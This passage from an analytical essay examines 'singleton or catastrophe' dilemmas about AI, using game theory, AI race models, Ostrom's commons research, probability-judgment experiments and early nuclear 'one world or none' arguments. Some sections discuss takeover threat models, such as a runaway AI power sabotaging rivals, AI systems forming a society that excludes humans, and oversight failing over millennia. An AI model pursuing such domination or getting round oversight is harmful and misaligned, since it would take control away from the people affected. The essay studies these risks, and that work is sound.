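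Most rivals deal with each other many times, and this changes the calculation. Suppose a player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. This weight on the future is lower for an impatient player, or for one who thinks the relationship may soon end. Suppose also that both players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Cooperating is worth R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

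δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so players can keep the bargain if they value the next round at least half as much as this one. If T is 50 instead, the threshold is 0.96, and only very patient players can keep the bargain. But two players who each expect the other to defect will both defect, however patient they are.

The same formula shows why slow detection is a problem. Suppose the payoffs are yearly amounts and a cheat collects T for k years before the other side notices. The condition becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 5, a player with a yearly weight of 0.9 will keep the bargain as long as the other side would discover cheating within about six and a half years. With T = 50, the other side would have to discover it in less than five months. An annual inspection would therefore protect the first bargain but not the second.

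People who make forced-dilemma arguments often describe unrestrained competition as fatal to everyone. Competitors who believe this should be more willing to hold back, because it lowers P. With T = 5 and R = 3, lowering P from 1 to −95 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.02. Someone who says that a race will kill all the racers, and also that the racers will never stop, has to explain why they would keep going. One good explanation is that the racers don't believe in the danger. Another is that each expects to win before it arrives.

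### A gain that nobody can take back

So far we have assumed that the victim of a defection can still punish it. Let D be what the defector gets in each later round, after the other side has responded. In the ordinary game D equals P, but a defector who has permanently weakened the other side will get more. The threshold is then (T − R)/(T − D). With T = 5 and R = 3, it is 0.5 when D is 1, 0.67 when D is 2, and 0.95 when D is 2.9. Once D reaches 3, which is what a player gets from cooperating, no weight below 1 is enough. If D is above 3, patience makes cooperation less attractive, since a patient player cares more about a permanent gain.

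Arguments that competition over AI must destroy the middle depend mostly on the possibility of a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Someone who expects to win such an advantage has no reason to fear retaliation, so repeated dealings become a single round with everything at stake. If AI can't provide that advantage, the competitors are ordinary rivals, who have often kept bargains for decades.

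Assadi considers whether economic growth alone could produce a large enough lead. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country that starts at 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure looks too high, because Britain grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. That is still far more than any country has today.

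But a rich country can't always conquer a poor one. North Korea's economy is roughly a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more influence than its wealth would. Conquest also depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard attacking is compared with defending at a given level of technology. Nuclear weapons let a weak state deter a strong one, but Assadi points out that if a single nuclear power learned to block everyone else's missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals. A speaker who predicts a decisive strategic advantage should therefore say what the leader would do with its lead and why nuclear-armed rivals couldn't prevent it.

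### What the models of an AI race assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a winner-takes-all race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

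The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the equilibrium is for each team to choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, or full safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with the number of teams and their enmity and falls as skill matters more.

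The formulas for all three levels of information give these chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum.

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

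More information also makes the race more dangerous in this table. When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how close the runner-up is, and a close race pushes the leader to cut precautions. At lower levels of enmity, though, public information can be safer than private.

The model gives a good reason to worry about racing, but it can't show that competition destroys the middle, because it assumes this. In the model, the first AI ends the contest, the teams choose only once, and nobody can respond to a rival who cuts corners. Even with those assumptions, disaster is far from certain. With two teams, public information and μ = 2, halving the enmity reduces the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%.

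Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model of two states, a number called decisiveness sets how much better performance raises a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 on their performance scale wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 98% of the time when it is 20. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. With public information, states that learn they are close cut corners, but states that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to do so.

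The race for the atomic bomb shows how ignorance can cause harm. The Manhattan Project went ahead partly because the American government didn't know how far Germany had got. As Emery-Xu and his co-authors note, Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Unlike these two models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets rivals watch one another and adjust as they go. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. In one of the paper's examples, the firms can't sustain permanent restraint if the hazard from racing is below 0.5 on the model's scale. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or hold back, depending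 on what each expects of the other. Above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

So danger can restrain competitors, as it did in the repeated game when P was very low. This is only partly reassuring, because the firms in the model care about their own profits, and a risk too small to slow them down could still be much too large for everybody else.

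Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model internally before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that later retaliation won't remove. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint can last only if the delay before discovery stays below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

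Trust matters as well as transparency. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models two firms that can each stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees the other's decisions immediately and knows that the other is rational, both stop. If a firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

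*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence from real people. It reports that players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on what had happened in earlier rounds. Their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict those choices once the analysis controlled for the other factors. These results are exploratory and come from a game with no real catastrophe, but they suggest that replacing reckless leaders with cautious ones might do less than changing the race itself.

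Falling behind doesn't always make a competitor reckless, though. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a trailing country won't use a risky technology before it catches up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or isn't very capable.

### Three things that could check competition

Competition could also shape the future without anybody winning. Assadi calls this an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over it.

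Three conditions could each prevent competition from destroying the middle. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but harmful. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same, as it did for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A strong defensive advantage would let each society ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders, for example, kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

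If competition will decide the future unless there is a world government, strong coordination or strong enough defence, then the chance that it decides the future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that no world government forms, a 0.5 chance that strong coordination fails if there is no world government, and a 0.5 chance that defence is too weak if both are missing. The minimum is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. The actual chance could be higher because a world government might form and still fail to control competition.

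Each chance has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened. Whatever prevents a world government, such as deep hostility between the great powers, would probably make coordination harder too. If the second and third chances are 0.8 and 0.7, the minimum is 34%.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing else would be enough. Assadi says it is difficult to see what else could work, but also gives examples of societies that defy competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without giving their followers any obvious advantage. Assadi adds that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. People today have far more wealth than they need to survive,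 and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out every inefficient practice. If growth and invention eventually stop, the pressure could return.

That is a reasonable worry about the distant future, but it doesn't justify certainty. Shared danger might also restrain rivals without a formal agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If competition decides the future in only 60% of the cases where all three conditions are missing, the minimum falls from 15% to 9%.

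The 15% isn't the chance that the middle will collapse, either. An evolutionary future could be a lasting multipolar world that turned out badly, with hundreds of rival powers for millions of years. Assadi deliberately leaves open how bad it would be.

Of the three conditions, coordination is most often dismissed in forced-dilemma arguments. Assadi describes two obstacles to it that would remain even if every government were rational. Governments may not know how strong their rivals are, and revealing their own strength could weaken it. They also can't bind themselves to keep their word. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they split the disputed territory 60–40 to avoid fighting. The weaker country has no assurance that the stronger one won't use its new territory to demand more.

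Technology might make it easier for countries to commit to a treaty. They could put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they cheat, or they could jointly build machines to enforce the treaty. But they could trust a joint machine only as much as they trusted its code. The organisers of a 2015 programming contest asked people to write harmless-looking software for a nuclear inspection that would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

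Some bargains need less trust because both sides gain from keeping them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, since a country that breaks it loses the benefits.

### Could several AI powers hold one another in check?

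A world with many powerful AI systems might last because none of them could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. If capability doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the runner-up. A leader with a three-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. If both then improve at the same rate, the ratio doesn't change. To dominate, the leader must improve so quickly that a short lead becomes a huge one before anyone catches up.

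Diminishing returns would make a runaway leader less likely. If each improvement takes more effort than the one before, the leader slows down first and its rivals gain on it. Developers have had to multiply the computing power they use each time they reduce a language model's prediction errors by the same amount again. However, a small reduction in errors can bring a large gain in ability, and AI systems that do their own research could greatly increase the effort available. So this pattern is only weak evidence against a runaway leader.

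The rivals can also combine. Suppose the leader has 30 units of power and seven others have 10 each. The leader can defeat any two of them, but not all seven. If the seven can see that the leader plans to defeat them one at a time, they have a strong reason to unite. European states did this against Napoleon, but it took them about 15 years and several failed coalitions. The rivals of a fast-moving AI power might have only months. The leader might use that time to sabotage rival projects through cyberattacks or to buy off some of the coalition's members.

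Disloyal generals and officials also limited the size of past empires, but an AI power that ran on loyal copies of one system might not have that problem. So although a lasting multipolar world seems quite possible, especially if leads are short and attacks are hard, we can't use the history of human empires to estimate how likely it is.

If the middle does last, competition could still erode what people value in it. Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal resources. One puts everything into growth and expands by 10% a year. The other spends a little on human welfare and expands by 9%. The second group's share of the resources falls to 29% after 100 years and about 0.01% after 1,000, even if nobody attacks it and no dictator takes over.

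Competition doesn't always reward the most ruthless. Humans evolved under harsh competition, and it probably helped produce friendship, fairness and anger at cheats, because cooperation within a group can help it beat other groups. Competition also doesn't always leave a single winner. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients in much the same water, yet thousands of species survive.

Cooperation tends to include those who have something to offer or the power to retaliate. Humans cooperate very well with one another but still raise and kill chickens for food. AI systems could likewise build a peaceful, varied society with no place for people in it. They might also cooperate only while it benefits them.

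This concern affects the value of a lasting middle, even if it doesn't affect how long the middle lasts. In the earlier example with invented values, staying in the middle was the better bet if the middle had more than a one-in-four chance of lasting. If erosion halves the value of a lasting middle from 100 to 50, the chance of lasting must be more than two in three.

### Commons that people govern themselves

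In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin made a similar argument about shared resources. Each herder gains by adding another animal to a common pasture, while everyone shares the damage, so together they ruin it. Hardin thought the state could prevent this only by either managing the pasture itself or dividing it into private property and enforcing the owners' rights.

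The political scientist Elinor Ostrom tested this claim against real cases, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described many communities that had done neither. One was the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which Assadi also discusses. In the 1970s, the fishers there limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots, spaced so that their nets didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting places and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the person whose turn it was, who had good reason to object. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have managed shared land in similar ways for centuries.

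These cases refute the claim that a shared resource must have either a central authority or private owners, but they don't show that self-government usually works. Ostrom also studied failures, including two other Turkish fisheries, and compared them with the successes to find out what made the difference.

She identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to meet. The resource and the group allowed to use it have clear boundaries. The rules suit local circumstances, and the people bound by them can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences. People can settle disputes cheaply. Outside governments respect the community's right to organise. In larger systems, small groups work within bigger ones.

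Several of these conditions suit slow, local and visible harms much better than they suit AI. Small first penalties make sense for overfishing, because the stock can recover and the offender can learn, but they are no use if the first serious violation causes a catastrophe or gives the offender a decisive strategic advantage. A global harm also falls on billions of people who have no part in making the rules, and no larger body can step in if the users fail. Hidden harms may be the hardest to police. A fisher can see a boat in the wrong place, but a developer's secret training run may look just like its permitted work, even to an inspector in the data centre.

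Ostrom's findings are therefore most useful as a guide to what an AI agreement would need. A small group of developers who depend on large, visible data centres would meet some of her conditions, while thousands of groups who could build dangerous systems on ordinary computers would meet very few.

### A checklist for claims about competition

Anyone who claims that competition will destroy the middle should be able to answer the five questions below. How much each answer matters depends on the others. For example, slow detection is tolerable if cheaters gain little, and even fast detection is useless if the other parties can't respond.

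The number of actors needs particular care, because adding more can increase or reduce the danger. Suppose each party to an agreement has an independent 2% chance of breaking it each year. The chance that nobody breaks it for ten years is 67% with two parties and only 13% with ten. If one violation is enough to cause disaster, that is a strong argument for having fewer parties. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues which found that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those firms towards speed. But if the main danger is that one party will dominate the rest, having more parties provides more potential members of a coalition against it.

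| Question | The middle is more likely to last if | The middle is more likely to collapse if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: how fast can one side pull ahead? | Others have time to respond | The contest is over before they can |
| Detectability: can others see a violation? | It leaves traces that inspectors can check | It looks like permitted work |
| First-strike gain: what does a cheat win? | A temporary gain, with retaliation to follow | A decisive strategic advantage |
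| Number of actors: how many can upset the balance? | A few can agree, or many can unite against a leader | Any one of many can cause a disaster |
| Defence: can a society protect itself? | Defending is cheaper than attacking | One successful attack is enough to destroy or disarm it |

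## Test whether options have been left out

A forced-dilemma argument can be right about both options it mentions and still fail because it leaves out others. The premise that the two options are exhaustive is then false, and their wording can hide the problem.

A pair of the form "A or not A" can't leave out an option, because "not A" covers everything that A doesn't. "Either the world has a singleton or it doesn't" is therefore true whatever happens, so we learn nothing about the future from it. "No singleton" covers a nuclear war, a thousand years of peace among rival states, and the world as it is today.

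"Either the world has a singleton or rival AI projects destroy it" sounds similar, but it makes a factual claim that could be false. A speaker can move from the first pair to the second without noticing. They start with "A or not A", which everyone accepts, and then describe one bad case of "not A", perhaps a race in which every developer drops its precautions. After that, they treat the bad case as though it were all of "not A". The listener still feels that the list is complete, although it now omits every other case of "not A".

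We repair the argument by adding the missing premise, "if not A, then this particular disaster", and then ask what supports it. Sometimes the support is good. For example, a surgeon who says a patient will either have the operation or die may know what happened to patients who refused it.

Critics can also read a false dilemma into somebody else's work. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that an essay by the futurist Max More implied only two choices: stop advanced AI out of fear, or pursue its benefits as fast as possible. Wood said this left out responsible development. In a comment, More replied that he had never posed that choice, and that his essay listed several measures that would slow AI down, such as holding its creators and users liable for harm. The two disagree about policy, since More distrusts central regulators, but neither thinks those are the only two choices. Critics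 can avoid this mistake by checking that somebody holds a forced dilemma before attacking it.

### What people do when a list is incomplete

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three psychologists published in 1978 on how people treat possibilities that a list leaves out. They showed college students a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

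Two other groups saw pruned trees, with only three of the six named branches plus "all other problems". The instructions told everybody that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. If people had allowed for the missing branches, their figure for "all other problems" would have risen to include them, but it rose by much less. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

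| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "All other problems" on the full tree | On the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. In the first pruned group, the battery's share was 43%, compared with 26% on the full tree. A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

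With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but these figures suggest the mechanics were somewhat more sensitive than that. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference is uncertain, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject were also less biased by the pruning, though they still didn't adjust fully.

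The effect has several possible explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, or they may think of them but put them under one of the remaining branches because the categories are vague. They may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They concluded that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that vague categories can add to the problem.

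Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, turned results like these into a general account. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The same event usually gets more support when we describe it as a list of specific cases rather than in vague terms. Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 30 and "something else" has 20, so catastrophe seems 60% likely. If we then replace "something else" with a treaty, a licensing system and a balance among several AI powers, with supports of 10, 15 and 20, the apparent likelihood of catastrophe falls to 30/75, or 40%, even though we have learned nothing new about the world.

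Doctors do this too. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) describes a test in which 59 hospital doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50% on average. The other half saw three further diagnoses as well, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". In another test, the wording affected whether medical students wanted a brain scan for a patient with a fever and headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% wanted one, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

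These experiments give us a reason to distrust the feeling that two vivid scenarios cover everything. Omissions are harder to notice in a forced dilemma than in the pruned fault tree, because a dilemma usually has no branch for "all other outcomes". But we can't use the experiments to calculate how much probability a particular dilemma has left out, because the psychologists had a fuller tree to compare with and there isn't one for the future of AI. The theory also has exceptions. It predicts that judgments of two complementary possibilities will add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals above and below that.

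A critic can exploit the same bias by describing eight middle outcomes in detail, one at a time, which can make each seem likelier than it is. Redelmeier and colleagues asked four groups of doctors to estimate the probability that a heart-attack patient would die in a particular period, with a different period for each group. The periods covered every possibility without overlapping, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the four averages added up to 164%. The remedy is to describe the extremes and the alternatives in about the same detail, then make all the probabilities add up to 100%.

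### When a failed search is evidence

A defender of a forced dilemma might reply that people have looked for a third option and haven't found one. That failure can be evidence that no third option exists. In "The No Alternatives Argument" (2015), the philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger worked out when it is. One of their motivating examples was string theory, which some physicists trust partly because they have failed to find a good rival to it.

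The argument concerns a theory and an unknown number of alternatives that would meet the same requirements. It says that failing to find an alternative makes the theory more probable, provided that:

- the failure matters only because of what it tells us about the number of alternatives
- the difficulty of the search doesn't depend on how many alternatives exist
- having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and a harder search never makes it less likely
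- having more alternatives never makes the theory more likely to be true
- for at least two numbers of alternatives that we consider possible, the larger number makes both a failed search and the theory less likely.

The last condition rules out anyone who is already certain how many alternatives there are, because they can't learn anything about the number from a failed search.

The theorem shows that confidence should rise, but the size of the rise depends on the search. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that no lasting third option exists. If one does exist, a search will find it with probability s. After a failed search, the chance that none exists is

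0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − s)).

| Chance that the search would have found an existing option | Chance that none exists, after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% |

A failed search may also mean that the problem is hard. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that s, the chance of finding an option if one exists, is 90% if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. After the search fails, the chance that no option exists rises from 30% to 46%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 72%. The higher chance that the problem is hard gives us a reason to keep looking.

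In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported others that nobody had yet conceived. For example, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a mechanism of heredity in the nineteenth century, and Stanford argues that they did not consider the kinds of explanation that later biologists accepted. If this happens regularly, then being unable to think of another option is weak evidence that none exists when the range of possible answers is large and poorly understood.

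New technology also adds to the political arrangements that are possible. Diplomats who discussed control of nuclear weapons in 1946 had no satellites to verify an agreement. By 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so a treaty could depend on those counts.

The search so far probably had only a modest chance of finding a good, lasting way to govern superintelligence, even if one exists. Relatively few people have worked on the problem, and many of them share the same assumptions. There would be better evidence that no good option exists if people with different expertise, and a strong interest in finding an alternative, had spent years looking and could explain why each attempt failed.

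### Split the scale into five questions

Many forced dilemmas about AI put every policy on a single scale from freedom to control. But a policy has several parts, and people can change one without changing the rest. We can split the scale into at least five questions.

| Question | Loosest | Intermediate | Tightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each developer | National governments, or a group of them under a treaty | One world authority |
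| What do they restrict? | Nothing beyond ordinary law | The largest training runs or the most dangerous uses | All advanced AI research |
| How intrusive is enforcement? | Developers report on themselves | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Officials monitor everyone's computers |
| How long does it last? | A few years, then it expires | It continues if members renew it | It has no end date |
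| How can people reverse it? | Any member can leave | A large majority can end it | No legal procedure can end it |

Three answers to each of five questions give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A dilemma between the loosest and tightest columns covers two of them. Some of the others make little sense, such as leaving every decision to developers while officials monitor everyone's computers. After crossing those out, we should ask for a reason to reject each one that remains.

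One reason can rule out many combinations. If self-reporting never works, that rules out 81 of the 243. If leaving decisions to each developer never works either, 108 remain. Neither reason counts against a treaty with inspectors that members renew every five years, so a speaker who wants to exclude that option needs to give another reason.

A quicker method than writing out hundreds of rows is to take the extreme that the speaker recommends and change one answer at a time. For the tightest column, this gives only ten variants. One keeps the world authority and the research ban but makes them expire after ten years. If the speaker can't explain why this would fail, they have made a case for a drastic restriction but not for a permanent one, a difference that matters a great deal to the price premise.

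An arrangement may look reasonable in a table even though no government would agree to it, so the number of combinations doesn't measure probability. The five questions may also miss some options. The fishers Ostrom studied at Alanya solved their problem by rotating fishing spots, which nobody would find by looking halfway between state control and private property. Another question could be how many parties carry out a plan. The researcher Andrew Critch raised this by arguing that many institutions might together achieve what some people assign to one group.

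### Two futures, a halt or a strange world

In 2026, a writer on animal advocacy claimed on an online forum that only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows, either because it reaches a natural limit or because people choose to stop it. In the other, superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with digital minds, molecular machines and self-replicating space probes. The writer was criticising activists who expect AI to transform technology while politics and farming stay much the same.

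Both options are broad. A slowdown could come from a scientific accident or a worldwide ban, and a strange world could be wonderful or contain no people. The pair is therefore quite close to "A or not A", which makes it hard to refute. But the conclusion that matters for animals, that no plausible future contains both transformative AI and factory farms, is much narrower.

The writer does give a separate reason against one intermediate case, in which AI stops improving at about the level of a very able human. Even then, the writer expects nearly everyone to lose their jobs and today's political order to disappear. That prediction needs its own support, but it does address the option directly.

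Asking the five questions reveals other cases. Governments might let superhuman AI do mathematics and medicine, but require approval before anyone deploys new physical technology. A few AI powers might expand into space and agree to leave life on Earth largely alone. A group that wanted to keep farming animals might use AI to lock in its own values. In each case, AI is extremely capable, and some people or systems still choose what to do with it. Even if AI could make cheap meat without animals, whoever is in charge might not want to stop farming them.

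The writer replies to one such worry by saying there is no obvious mechanism that would keep today's political forces working after AGI. But the writer searched only briefly before finding none, and the AI-enforced constitution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe is one possible mechanism. The criticism of the activists is still fair, because anybody who assumes that farming laws will survive AGI unchanged is making a bold prediction, but it doesn't show that every future with farms is implausible.

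### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a better method for listing options. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If both premises are true, humanity doesn't survive, so at least one must be false in every future where it does. This division covers every such future as a matter of logic, whether or not anyone has imagined them all.

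They look a few thousand years ahead. They use "destroy" to mean extinction, near-extinction, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. A world where AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives counts as survival. They then divide each half of the list in two and raise a different main objection to each story.

| Survival story | Which premise fails | Main obstacle |
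|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science proves too hard | AI becomes extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and AI can help to improve AI |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | Developers are in a race, and everyone would have to agree |
| Alignment: powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy people | Powerful AI destroys humanity | AI and humans compete for resources and control |
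| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Powerful AI destroys humanity | Safeguards are fallible, and small risks add up over millennia |

At this second level, logic no longer guarantees that the list is complete. Cappelen and colleagues call these the four main paths and discuss several cases that don't fit neatly. AI might keep people in something like a wildlife refuge, people might escape to other planets, or several hostile AI systems might be locked in a stable conflict that prevents any of them from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues treat the last case as an extreme form of oversight, and say that the balance between danger and safety would fluctuate until one bad period proved fatal. That objection is plausible over thousands of years. But a balance among AI systems doesn't depend on people detecting and disabling dangerous systems, as human oversight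 does, so I would want a separate estimate of how long it could last.

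## Check the record of earlier arguments of this form

People have argued this way before, and some of the deadlines they set have passed. The best-known examples come from the early nuclear age, when eminent scientists and philosophers said that the world must unite or perish.

### What the early nuclear arguments predicted

The argument predates the atomic bomb. In *Competition*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Power*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that only a single international government with a monopoly of armed force could end the competition between states, and that the alternative was death for a large share of the people in civilised countries. Twelve days after Hiroshima, The Nation's *Atom Bomb* had the phrase "One World or None" in its headline.

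In 1946 the same phrase, which Thiel still quotes, became the title of a one-dollar paperback that sold 100,000 copies, according to its publisher, the Federation of American Scientists (2007). It had 17 contributors, including five Nobel prizewinners. Time's *World War III Preview* reported their estimate that one bomb exploding above Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. The chemist Irving Langmuir thought the Soviet Union might build a bomb within three years, while the general in charge of the American project had told the Senate it would take 20 to 60. Langmuir was only months out, since the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Time also reported that the chemist Harold Urey expected Americans to lose their liberties to a military dictatorship long before the bombs fell, which did not happen.

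Russell (1945) was more definite about the remedy. In August 1945, he wrote in *The Bomb and Civilization* that "either war or civilization must end", and that an international authority should control all uranium and have the sole power to make atomic bombs. He feared that this was utopian and proposed a second-best plan in which the United States would use its temporary lead to impose disarmament on almost everyone else, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. In a 1946 article, "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", he repeated that only an international government holding all the serious weapons could permanently prevent great wars. By December 1947 he had added a rough deadline, telling a London audience that the world must have such a government "in a very few years or we perish" (NZPA, *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*).

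Russell did give a reason for rejecting the middle. According to The Spectator (1947), he accepted that inspectors might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime, but thought only a world government could stop them once a war had started. That is a good answer to what disturbance would end the middle, but it assumes that a major war would come, which was the claim that most needed an argument.

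Russell wanted the willing nations to form an alliance that would coerce the rest, by war if necessary. Scholars still disagree about how far he went. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that he favoured threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control, and that he aimed to avoid fighting. Nigel Lawson, later a British chancellor, heard Russell speak when Lawson was a schoolboy and remembered him calling for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. On either account, a dilemma about preventing nuclear war led Russell, who was famous for opposing wars, to consider risking one.

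### The Baruch Plan

The United States government made its own proposal in June 1946. The financier Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission, "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction." In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. Nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found one outside the Authority's control would know at once that somebody was cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

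The commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had no real chance of being adopted, according to the Department of Energy.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. If Gromyko was right, trying for international control had almost no chance of producing it, so the price premise failed, however terrible the alternative was.

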